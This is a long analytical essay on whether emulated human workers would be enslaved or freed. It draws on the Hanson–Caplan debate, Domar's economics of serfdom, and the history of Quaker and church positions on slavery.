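# Would emulated workers be freed? What the abolition of slavery suggests

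## What emulated workers would be, and what the history of abolition can show

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, the program could presumably do the job of its original (the person whose brain was copied), and whoever controlled the computer would have a skilled worker that runs on electricity. People who worry about how such workers would fare often take comfort from the abolition of slavery. In 1770 slavery was lawful in every European colony in the Americas, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country there to end it. They reason that if societies that relied on slave labour gave it up, a later society would free its emulations too.

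The comparison depends on whether the causes that ended slavery, which historians still dispute, would also apply to a worker who exists on a server. The economist Robin Hanson expects slavery to be uncommon among emulations, but Bryan Caplan, also an economist, has argued on the blog Bet On It that employers would treat them as slaves.

### From a brain to a program

*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes scanning the structure of one brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The engineers would not need to understand the mind they had copied.

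*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of what emulating a brain would take. Researchers first record neurons firing in a living brain and, ideally, switch some of them on and off to see what follows. The next stage starts after death, so with present methods an emulated worker would be made from the brain of somebody who had died. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice while people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Finally, modellers turn the diagram into equations, tune them against the recordings, and connect the resulting model to a robotic or simulated body.

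In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. The distinction also matters for slavery, since a diary model could produce a moving complaint about captivity because its training text made one likely, while an emulation would complain for the reasons its original would have had.

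Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers have managed only roughly half. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Better microscopes and AI tracing have cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The online report summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that running a human-scale model requires 1 to 3 petabytes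 of memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second.

Most of the excitement of 2026 has been about fruit flies. In March the company Eon Systems described a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) sets out a brain model of about 140,000 neurons, each reduced to a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The model exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. A handful of output neurons steer movement controllers that engineers had trained separately to imitate real flies, and the team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

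Then in September, Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the labour at the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work. Within days people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The system in the title had been overtrained on a single music track and made little use of its visual input. A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays, or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess or fit the rest.

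Some projects with similar names do not aim to emulate a brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition the twin would be a simulation, however good it was. Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote the 2025 report, is a scientist at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. In May 2026 the institute estimated that full fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation was likely a few decades away.

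### What an owner would control

Slavery gives someone else control over a worker's actions, earnings and exposure to pain. Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, treats these controls as separate property rights and describes four ways in which owners have packaged them. Under full control, the owner dictates what the worker does and enforces it with pain, as in galleys, mines and cotton fields. Under mixed control, which was more common for domestic servants and in skilled work, the worker decides many details, is rarely punished and keeps some income, perhaps enough to buy freedom eventually. The third arrangement resembles debt. The worker owes a fixed payment, a share of earnings or both, but otherwise chooses a job and a home, as some slaves in southern American cities did. In the fourth, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates for a ransom.

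This breakdown is useful for emulations because a law might remove one control and leave the others. An owner forbidden to cause pain could still decide what an emulation works on, keep everything it earns, and switch it off. But the breakdown also blurs distinctions that historians care about. Hanson lists indentured servitude, in which people signed away their labour for a term of years, as a temporary form of slavery. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that no historian he knew of regards the two as equivalent. The objection is a good one, because an indenture ran out and did not pass to the servant's children. Slavery in the American South lasted for life, and a child took the status of its mother. The corresponding rule for emulations would make every copy of an enslaved worker a slave from its first moment.

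The terms for ending slavery also differ in meaning. Abolition makes slavery, or only the slave trade, illegal. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 but did not pass the act against slavery in its colonies until 1833, so for 26 years a British planter could lawfully own people but not import them. Emancipation frees people who are already enslaved, through a law, a war or a decree. Manumission is the freeing of one slave by one owner, sometimes in return for payment from the slave, which is called self-purchase. The differences would be greater for emulations. A ban on selling copies would not free any that were already running, and an owner could manumit one copy while keeping the file it came from.

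### Four differences from enslaved humans

Most of the numbers for emulated workers come from *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which applies standard economics to a world full of them. The numbers apply to one scenario, and Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Fitch raised that figure with him in an interview (*So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*).

Copying changes the supply of workers. Hanson imagines training one emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes possibly billions or even trillions of copies from each of about 1,000 originals. Slaveholders could not copy workers. According to Hanson, raising a child in slavery took too long to be profitable through most of history, and slave populations shrank until war replenished them. With emulations,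 copies of a single captive could staff an industry. Copying also makes workers hard to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) faces this problem with future AI systems, which operators can clone or fork at will.

Emulated workers who run faster than humans would experience a longer wait for justice. In Hanson's scenario, a typical emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, so it experiences nearly three years in one calendar day. The 26 years between Britain's two acts would feel like 26,000 years to it. Hanson also expects emulations to become too set in their ways to compete after a few subjective centuries, or a few calendar months, so an emulation's whole working life could fit within one session of a legislature.

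Emulations can also be restored from backup and, to some degree, edited. Hanson thinks they could afford to archive a copy at least every five subjective minutes, or every 0.3 seconds of real time at the typical speed. If an emulation died or learned how to organise a revolt, its owner could restore a copy from before that happened, which no slaveholder could do with a slave. How far owners could edit emulations is less certain. Hanson's scenario allows about 1,000 useful tweaks to a mind but no deeper redesign, because he expects brains to remain poorly understood. If he is wrong, an owner might be able to remove the wish to leave, which motivated much of what slaves did to gain their own freedom.

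Finally, an emulation exists only on hardware, and somebody owns the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Emulations might need different machines, but the figure gives an idea of how few owners there could be. A human fugitive could sleep in a swamp, but an emulated one would need a host who had petabytes of memory and was willing to keep it running. In Hanson's scenario, most emulations also fear that someone will steal a copy of them and enslave or torture it. The thief could run the copy on private computers that outsiders cannot inspect, and the free version would not notice anything missing.

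### Whether anyone is there to free

Calling an emulation a slave assumes that it is a conscious person, and the argument from abolition depends on that assumption. People who think consciousness requires living tissue reject it, because they believe that even a perfect emulation would feel nothing. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind" while tacitly taking an extreme position in it. In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan added that a book about trillions of emulations, with little about the humans living beside them, makes sense only if the emulations are literally conscious. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, noted that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap depends on philosophical assumptions that must be true for the technology to succeed. Zanichelli and colleagues do not discuss consciousness in their report.

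The history bears instead on what people with power believe. A legislature that thought emulations were just clever software would have no reason to free them, even if they were suffering, and much of the public may well think the same. Shiller defines digital minds by outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, partly because these traits are likely to shape how people respond, whatever is going on inside the system.

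### What to ask of each case, and how far to trust the answers

The historical evidence comes from ten episodes, running from the Quakers' turn against slaveholding to present-day Mauritania. This report asks the same four questions about each. The first is who had the power to free the enslaved. That body, the deciding polity, was sometimes a parliament an ocean away from the plantations and sometimes an assembly of slaveholders. In South Carolina, by the figures Hansen cites, as much as 57 percent of the population was enslaved, and none of those people could vote. The second question is whether conscience, money, fear, the needs of an army or something else moved the deciding polity. The third is what the enslaved could do for themselves, by revolting, running away, testifying or saving to buy their freedom. The fourth is whether the conditions that made these motives and actions effective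 would still hold if the workers were emulations.

The answers cannot be combined into a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases where nothing else is known, gives the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* independent trials as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all ten episodes had ended in freedom, which they did not, that chance would be 11/12, or about 92 percent. But the episodes were not independent. Quakers helped to found the British campaign, the payment to British slaveholders was part of the law that the campaign won, news of the revolt in Saint-Domingue alarmed slaveholders all over the Americas, and Britain's navy later pressed Brazil to stop importing Africans. If the whole chain counts as one success, the formula gives 2/3. Even that figure depends on the disputed assumption that emulations would be another case of the same kind.

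Possible causes also outnumber cases. Even if only four conditions mattered, such as distant lawmakers, a free press, a credible threat of revolt and money to compensate the owners, each could be present or absent, making 16 combinations. Ten episodes cannot cover all of them, so several explanations will fit the record equally well.

The choice of period also favors the optimistic view, because most of the cases fall between about 1750 and 1890, when slavery was ending across the Atlantic world. A forecaster in 1700, looking back on several thousand years of slavery, would have had good reason to expect it to last for thousands more. Slavery also didn't end completely. When Hanson wrote his post, he put the share of the world's people in slavery at about 0.3 percent, mostly through debt bondage.

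A single case can show how a particular route to freedom worked and what it required. Self-purchase, for example, required an owner who let the slave keep some earnings, a price the slave could hope to reach, and a court or custom that made the owner honour the bargain. We can ask whether each of these conditions would hold for an emulation without knowing how likely emulations are to be freed.

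## The dispute between Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan over whether emulations would be slaves

Hanson and Caplan both teach economics at George Mason University. They argued about *The Age of Em* on their blogs and over lunch through the summer of 2016, and in October they debated in public at the Soho Forum (Caplan 2016). They agreed that employers in a competitive market would look for the most productive emulations, but disagreed about whether those emulations would be slaves.

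The dispute began when Hanson wrote that employers in advanced industries hardly ever hurt their workers and inferred that pain is a poor motivator. Caplan replied that these employers avoid hurting workers because the workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan thinks fear of execution drove them to build a bomb quickly. Like those scientists, an emulation on somebody else's computer could not quit.

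### Caplan's five steps

By July, Hanson was complaining that Caplan kept pointing to the literature on slavery without giving an argument. Caplan (2016) then gave one in five steps. He claimed that a large majority of emulations, though not all, would in effect be slaves, and that they would have little human personality.

Caplan argues that human empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, so most people would not see emulations as human, and their legal systems would not recognize them as human either. He adds that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in, and that with no moral or legal barrier they would do whatever was most profitable, with slavery as an option.

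Caplan's third step is that a selfish owner's only reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of how much they can do. In an earlier post, he explained that an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. Owners who could only guess at ability therefore punished people pointlessly when they set high quotas, and many also offered rewards.

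The fourth step is that copying would remove the guesswork about how much an emulation can do. The owner makes a few dozen copies of an emulation, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel, and records what they achieve. Every later copy must match that standard or suffer horrible pain. In the last step, owners select docile minds, much as farmers breed docile animals, so they have little reason to fear an organised revolt. Humans would not relent later either, because the cost of treating emulations well would grow with the emulation economy.

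Caplan doesn't think this would be a bad future. He doubts that emulations would be conscious, and if they were not, humans would become fabulously rich without hurting anyone.

### Hanson's reply

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson said only that there was no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves. His fullest case is the survey on Overcoming Bias that prompted Caplan's five steps, and much of it concerns the kind of work emulations would do. Hanson argues that full control, the harshest of the survey's four arrangements, suits simple physical work, but that most emulations would have complex jobs, in which motivation matters and sabotage is expensive. He thinks employers would get more out of them through mixed control or debt, and could use either without owning them. He allows that full slavery might be more efficient in some parts of a very large economy.

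Hanson also points to how emulations would begin. The first scans would destroy the brain, and he expects the first people scanned to be well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery. He argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that either these people regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody has to kill them against their will.

This is a good objection to the idea that emulations would be slaves from the first day, but it applies much less to later copies. A volunteer can bargain before the scan but has no say over what a buyer does with the file ten years later. If the person has already died when scanned, as present methods would require, they cannot even withdraw consent when the law changes. Hanson concedes that attitudes to slavery might shift.

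Hanson's survey lists several reasons why slavery has become rarer, including stronger states, fewer wars, more complex jobs and better credit markets. He expects these trends to continue among emulations, but he also expects easier monitoring and fewer escapes, which would favor slavery. The credit explanation looks doubtful. Hanson had suggested that weak credit markets might explain why American slaveholders did not turn their slaves into debtors, although he thought a more likely reason was that force worked well on plantations. Hansen pointed out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves. Credit could help future owners buy emulations just as easily as it could help emulations buy their freedom.

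In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson argues that owners would prioritize docility only if rebellions were frequent and costly. In that case, he argues, slavery would be at a disadvantage, either because of the rebellions or because owners would have to fill creative jobs with extremely docile workers. Caplan finds it unsurprising that owners would prioritize docility, since they needn't spend anything on frightening a docile slave. Owners in the American South sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason.

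The price data in Hanson's survey give Caplan some support. Hanson found no figures on docility itself, but Southern buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away. They paid less for one whose owner had chosen to sell, perhaps because they suspected a troublemaker. They also paid extra for artisan skills, so they valued more than obedience.

Much of Hanson's book depends on this point. Caplan checked five random pages and called the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63 percent wrong from the same notes, and said the figure would drop to 31 percent if Caplan gave up the idea that emulations would be like robots.

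### When owning a worker pays

Hanson expects emulations to earn barely more than it costs to run them. The work of the economist Evsey Domar helps explain why this matters for slavery. Domar asked why Russian peasants, free in 1550, were serfs a century later. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), he revived an old idea that slavery and serfdom are profitable when labour is scarce.

Where good land is free, a family can farm its own and keep all that it grows. Nobody will then work for a landowner who offers less, and a landowner who offers as much has nothing left over. Landowners can live off other people's work only if the government stops the peasants from moving. They can then take whatever a peasant produces above subsistence, the minimum that keeps the peasant alive and working. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work cannot all exist at once, though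 any two can. In Russia, conquests along the Volga drew peasants away from the centre, and landowners competed for those who stayed. The state, which needed landowners to serve as soldiers, took away the peasants' right to leave.

Domar also gives a rule for when an owner would free a slave. Let *Pf* be what a free worker produces and *Ps* what a slave produces, and let *Wf* be the free worker's wage and *Ws* the cost of keeping the slave. An owner who cares only about profit will refuse to free anybody unless

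*Pf* − *Ps* > *Wf* − *Ws*.

Slavery is unprofitable only if a free worker's extra output exceeds the extra cost of paying one. Two readers arrived at the same rule in the comments under Caplan's post. John Hare had once employed a prisoner on work release, who was too afraid of going back to a real cell to disagree with him and got less done than he did later as a free man. Miguel Madeira answered that this wasn't enough to make slavery unprofitable, because the lost output had to be greater than the saving on wages.

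As population grows and land fills up, the free wage falls towards subsistence and the right-hand side of the rule shrinks towards zero. An employer then does better with a free worker who is even slightly more productive than a slave. Domar writes that owning people becomes pointless, and slaves "become free provided they stay poor." Population growth might take centuries to push wages that low. Emulations could do it much faster, because anyone with a spare computer and a suitable file can add a worker for as long as the worker earns more than it costs to run.

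Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, report that most economic historians reject Domar's hypothesis. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe after 1348, but serfdom then declined in the west and hardened in the east. Domar admitted that his model could not explain why serfdom did not return in England, and thought that the landowners there may have been too divided to restore it. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards tested the hypothesis with politics held constant by comparing Bohemian villages in 1757, all under the same system of serfdom. They found that landlords took more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to workers, though the effect was modest. Scarce labour seems to encourage coercion, but only where a government already permits it.

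*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2009) argues that scarce labour affects coercion in opposing ways. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes forcing them more rewarding, as Domar thought. But it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes them harder to coerce. Plentiful labour makes it more worthwhile to invest in the means of coercion, because there are more people to use them on. Emulations would be extremely plentiful, and without a host they would have nowhere to go, so only the effect on prices would favour their freedom.

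### Force and careful work

Domar's rule doesn't specify how much less a slave produces than a free worker. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) argues that this depends on whether a job mostly needs effort or mostly needs care. Fear may make a worker dig or carry harder, but fear and anger also agitate people, which makes them worse at delicate work. So owners used pain and close supervision for heavy, simple jobs and ordinary rewards for careful ones. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free. Klein and colleagues found a similar split on Bohemian estates, where landlords used serfs for unskilled tasks that were easy to watch and paid people to do the rest.

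A resentful worker can also break things. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 of livestock, tools, buildings and other property vulnerable to sabotage, a quarter of the average slave's price. The Roman figures he cites put the plantings tended by a vineyard slave at about five times the slave's price. An emulation that maintained a bank's software would be closer to the Roman case. Its owner could restore a damaged system from backup, but only after noticing the damage.

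Acemoglu and Wolitzky give another reason why coercion goes with low-skill work. In their model, employers coerce workers harder when those workers become more useful to them, so a coerced worker is better off not learning the skills the current employer wants.

Caplan answers that studies of motivation mostly cover people who are free to quit. When Hanson asked who believed that torture would make the world's most productive people more productive, Caplan replied, "If they're not free to quit, I think exactly that." He grants that slave labourers in Soviet and Nazi camps usually produced little, but says the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to produce goods.

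His best example of forced skilled work remains the Soviet bomb, which shows that people can do first-rate physics in fear of their lives. But it isn't evidence that fear made them faster, because spies had supplied the design of the American bomb, and nobody can rerun the project without the threat.

An owner of emulations could threaten one set of copies, pay another, and compare the results, which would settle a question that the historical record cannot. If rewards beat threats only because owners can't measure ability, as Caplan believes, then measuring it with his test copies would make threats work for nearly every job. If fear spoils careful work, as Fenoaltea believes, better measurement would not make threats work for jobs that need care.

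I find Fenoaltea's side of this more convincing for most skilled jobs, partly because test results would also go out of date.

Hanson commented under Caplan's first post that people in many jobs keep learning about their customers, tools and suppliers. A copy that has spent a year with one client would therefore differ from the worker its owner tested.

### What a surplus of 1 can pay for

Suppose wages are so low that an emulation costing 100 a year to run earns only 101. If it is free, it keeps the extra 1. If somebody owns it, the owner can take at most 1 a year and has to pay every cost of keeping it enslaved out of that.

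Suppose the owner hires a free emulation as an overseer, also for 101 a year. If the overseer watches 50 slaves, that adds 2.02 to the cost of each, and the owner loses 1.02 a year on every slave. The owner would break even only if the overseer watched 101 slaves, which allows less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. Lower output would also eliminate the profit. If resentment cuts a slave's work by 1 percent, the slave earns 99.99 and no longer covers its own electricity and hardware.

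A reader commenting under the Overcoming Bias survey makes this point with an even smaller surplus of 0.1 percent, but then raises the difficulty that an owner could bring up one emulation under harsh punishment, copy it, and let the copies believe that the punishment would resume if they slacked. This would spread the cost of the punishment across all of them.

Let the regime cost 500,000 to develop. For a single worker this is absurd, since the owner would need 500,000 years to earn it back. A million copies bring in a surplus of 1 million a year between them, and the owner recovers the money in six months. In general, the owner's yearly gain on each copy in the first year is

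*s* − *d* − *m* − *F*/*N*,

where *s* is the surplus, *d* the output lost through bad motivation, *m* the cost of watching one copy, *F* the cost of developing the regime and *N* the number of copies. Copying shrinks only the last term. If watching each copy still costs 0.60 a year, a million copies yield 400,000 and the owner waits 15 months instead of six. If the regime cuts output by 1 percent, every copy runs at a loss, and having a million of them just makes the loss bigger.

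Mass copying therefore keeps slavery profitable only if the copies need almost no supervision and work almost as well as free emulations would. This is why docility matters so much to Caplan's case. An owner with a million docile copies would make money even at a surplus of 1, but an owner who had to rely on fear probably would not.

The owner could also collect more easily through debt. Hanson thinks debt would be good enough, and the figures support him. An emulation that produces a surplus of 1.00 a year, owes 0.50 of it for its training and keeps the rest has a reason to work well without an overseer. The owner gives up half the surplus but saves the cost of extracting it.

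### What depends on sympathy and what depends on profit

Two of Caplan's steps depend on moral attitudes. If voters and judges cared about emulations, they could outlaw slavery however profitable it was, and the humans in control at the start would have to obey that law. The claims about imperfect information and test copies are about profit alone. Caplan's argument about docility involves both profit and moral attitudes, because owners would select for docility to save money, but his prediction that humans will never relent is about politics. Hanson's points about complex jobs and low wages are also about profit, while his argument about volunteers depends on a world that already condemns slavery.

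Neither man has much evidence about how much sympathy people would feel for emulations. In 2017 Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that people in a survey would want to avoid hurting artificial characters who talked and behaved expressively. Caplan declined, arguing that survey answers are a poor guide to behavior, since many people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered instead to bet that no country of more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery there, to AIs. Both also cited television shows. Hanson pointed to *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*, and Caplan to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people turn cold on learning that someone is a machine. Caplan expects humans to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, whose treatment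 on farms is a rival precedent to abolition.

The lower the profit from slavery, the less sympathy it would take to make it unprofitable. With a surplus of 1, slavery stops paying if customers will spend 1 percent more on the work of free emulations, or if the law imposes a small risk of a fine. But customers would have to know which emulations were free, and a legal minimum wage would raise the surplus again and give owners a reason to hide their slaves.

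The low-wage argument also gives little reason to expect that the first emulations would be free. They would compete with humans, and might each earn 1,000 and cost 100 to run. An overseer at the same wage, shared among 50 slaves, would cost 20 per slave and leave the owner 880. Slavery would therefore be most profitable when Caplan expects humans to be setting the rules, and those rules could remain after the profits had gone. Domar notes that serfdom could survive long after free land had run out, and that owners might keep slaves for prestige or because a slave was more reliable than a hired man.

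Domar's argument explains why an owner would give up ownership once it stops being profitable, but not why anyone would grant rights. An owner with nothing to lose might not fight abolition very hard, but a legislature would still have to want it. Historians debate a related question, whether British slavery was already in decline before Parliament ended it.

Ending ownership would not give emulations much power either. In Domar's crowded society, landowners do well without slaves because they collect rent from people who have to live somewhere. Emulations would likewise rent computers. Hanson suggests that an emulation whose earnings slipped from 101 to 99 could run more slowly to save money, but its landlord and employer would have to allow it. If either refused, the landlord could switch it off even without owning it.

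## The Quakers and the churches

Quakers around Philadelphia freed their slaves in the eighteenth century although no law required it. Even Pennsylvania's gradual abolition act of 1780 let owners keep the people they already held if they registered them. Hanson and Caplan had little evidence of how far sympathy would restrain the owners of emulations. The Quakers provide some, since they gave up valuable property largely out of conscience, but other Christians who read the same Bible kept their slaves.

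### From a protest to a ban

The Society of Friends, or Quakers, began in England in the mid-seventeenth century, and many of its early converts in the colonies owned slaves. Local meetings answered to monthly meetings, monthly meetings to quarterly ones, and quarterly meetings to a yearly meeting that made the rules for a whole region. The yearly meeting therefore governed the Quakers around Philadelphia, and enslaved people had no part in it.

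In 1688 four men from Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against slavery based on the Golden Rule. About half of local Quakers owned slaves at the time, according to Teaching American History's *Protest of the Germantown Mennonites against Slavery*. The four men argued that people who think theft is wrong should not buy stolen goods, and asked what pacifist masters would do if their slaves rose up to fight for freedom. Mueller's *Protest, 1688* recounts that the Quaker monthly meeting passed the paper to the quarterly meeting, which found it too weighty to decide. The yearly meeting then declined to judge a matter that affected so many other places.

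For the next 70 years the yearly meeting moved against slavery in very small steps, which Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* (1843) traces through the minutes. In 1696 it advised members not to encourage the import of slaves. Quakers in Chester kept asking for stronger measures, and in 1716, at their urging, the meeting asked members to avoid buying newly imported people, but called this "only caution and not censure." Fear was also a motive, as in 1714 the meeting agreed with Quakers in London that a growing number of slaves could be dangerous.

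Quakers sometimes used discipline against critics of slavery. Benjamin Lay once stood barefoot in the snow outside a meeting house to show how poorly masters clothed their slaves. According to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, the Society of Friends expelled him for publishing attacks on slaveholding members.

John Woolman was more patient. In 1742 his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but told the buyer and seller that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. In 1754 he published an essay against slavery, and the yearly meeting sent its members a letter against it too, telling owners to consider their slaves as "souls committed to your trust." Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, probably drafted the letter, though some historians credit Woolman.

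The meeting went further in 1758, during the Seven Years' War, when raids were killing and capturing settlers on the frontier. Its members took the violence as a judgment from God. They agreed that anyone who bought or sold slaves could no longer attend business meetings, and that the meeting would refuse that person's contributions to the poor. They also urged owners to free the people they held, and sent Woolman and three others to visit the owners at home.

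In 1774 the meeting made buying, selling or giving away a slave grounds for disownment, and in 1776 it added owning one. Haverford College's *Manumitted* (2021) explains that a disowned Quaker lost membership and suffered social stigma, but could still come to worship. Nobody lost membership for slaveholding until 1778, by which time the visitors had already persuaded most owners to free their slaves. The monthly meeting in Philadelphia disowned seven slaveholders that year and one the next, and by 1783 it had no slaveholders left. Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* describes surviving papers for 339 people whom Quaker families in the region freed between 1765 and 1790.

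The rules grew more detailed as members found ways around them. The 1758 minute covered people who bought a worker for so many years that the purchase amounted to slavery. In 1774 the meeting told members not to hire slaves from other owners or act as executors for estates that included slaves. But it could discipline only its own members. A Quaker in Salem, New Jersey, sold two girls for long terms and later regretted it. The local meeting got one girl released, but there is no sign that it could make the other girl's buyer let her go.

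Some meetings also worked out what former owners owed. In 1779 a committee in New Garden, Pennsylvania, considered the case of Caesar, who had worked as a slave for about ten years after he turned 21. It deducted one year for the cost of nursing him through smallpox and allowed him £5 for each of the other nine. It also confirmed that £42 he had been setting aside, as a condition of his freedom, was his own. The owner's heirs agreed to the total of £87 and signed a new manumission because the committee thought the old one too weak to protect him. In a similar case in Burlington, one of the former slaves had died, so the money went to the next of kin. A committee trying to pay an emulation for past work might find that the owner had deleted the copy that did it, and would then have to decide whether the surviving copies were its heirs.

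### Why expulsion worked in Pennsylvania

The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks that the Quakers were at first concerned with their own identity. Reformers feared that the Society had grown less devout than its founders, and refusing to own slaves, like refusing to fight, became a mark of a real Quaker. If he is right, a similar revival in another group could help emulations even if its members had no great affection for them, as long as the members felt that owning such workers was beneath them.

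Brown also points to the low cost of freeing slaves. In the northern colonies, slaves were mostly 5 to 10 percent of the population and did the same work as poor white people, so a Quaker could free them without bringing down the whole economy. Quakers in Barbados, where the economy depended on sugar and slavery, silenced their dissenters and never became important abolitionists. London's Quakers, who owned hardly any slaves, readily approved of the Pennsylvania policy but were reluctant to lobby Parliament. In 1784, American Methodists, who had many southern members, adopted a similar rule requiring members to free their slaves on a timetable or leave, but suspended it within months.

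By this reasoning, the Quaker approach would suit the low-wage economy that Hanson predicts, but the more profitable early years would look like Barbados.

There were attempts in Pennsylvania to limit or soften slavery by law before the Quakers there had freed their own slaves. William Penn, the colony's founder, tried to improve the treatment of slaves by law, but the assembly voted him down. Pennsylvania later put a duty of £20 on each imported slave, which the Queen struck out. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting dates the first minute about pressing those in power to suppress the slave trade to 1785, though Benezet had started much earlier. In his pamphlets, he took up the colonists' talk of natural rights in their quarrel with Britain and asked about the natural rights of Africans. By 1785 the Meeting's members had freed their own slaves, so nobody could tell them to do that first, a demand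 that was awkward for most American politicians.

The approach would be hard to repeat with emulations, because expulsion only hurts an owner who values belonging to the group. If most emulations ran in the data centres of a few companies, a church could expel an executive, but the company would still own the machines. A religious group could refuse to use enslaved emulations, as some Quakers refused slave-made goods, and might make the practice less respectable. Enforcement would also be harder, because a committee visiting the owner of private computers couldn't see whether emulations were running on them. In Burlington in 1781, visitors discovered three young people still held as slaves in one family, apparently just by continuing to visit.

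### How other churches defended slavery

Catholic colonies in the Americas generally gave slaves more religious protection than British ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brown says that priests in much of Spanish America baptised slaves and married them in church, and that slaves could bring complaints of ill treatment. The Church hoped to produce better masters. The Jesuits, a Catholic order, were also the largest corporate slaveholders in the Americas.

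Church leaders had long taken both sides on slavery. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) notes that Pope Innocent VIII accepted a hundred enslaved Moors as a gift in 1488 and gave them to cardinals and nobles, while another pope condemned slavery in 1537. When German serfs argued in 1525 that Christ had died to set people free, Martin Luther answered that an earthly kingdom needed both free men and slaves. In 1729 two senior British law officers gave the opinion that baptism did not free a slave.

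Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, wrote one of the best-known biblical defences of slavery in 1841. He began with Noah's curse on Canaan, the son of Ham, which many slaveholders took to apply to Africans. He pointed out that God had blessed Abraham, who owned servants, and that the law in Leviticus allowed Israelites to buy slaves from the peoples around them and leave them to their children. He added that Jesus lived in a society with slaves and never told anyone to free them, and that Paul told servants to obey their masters. He also argued that the Golden Rule could not conflict with slavery, because the command to love one's neighbour appears in the same law of Moses that permits slavery.

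Abolitionists had good replies to some of this. In the 1670s the Quaker missionary William Edmundson asked why the curse of Ham, even if real, should last for ever when Christ had removed the divisions between peoples. The 1754 letter cited the death penalty in Exodus for man-stealing, a charge that fitted the Atlantic slave trade closely. But no abolitionist could find a verse ordering all masters to free their slaves. Stringfellow treated the specific rules about slaves as God's settled opinion of slavery, while Quakers took the general commands as the standard and regarded the rules as concessions to a harsher age. Both readings were careful, and the Bible, which regulates slavery in some places and commands universal love in others, has no passage on which should take precedence.

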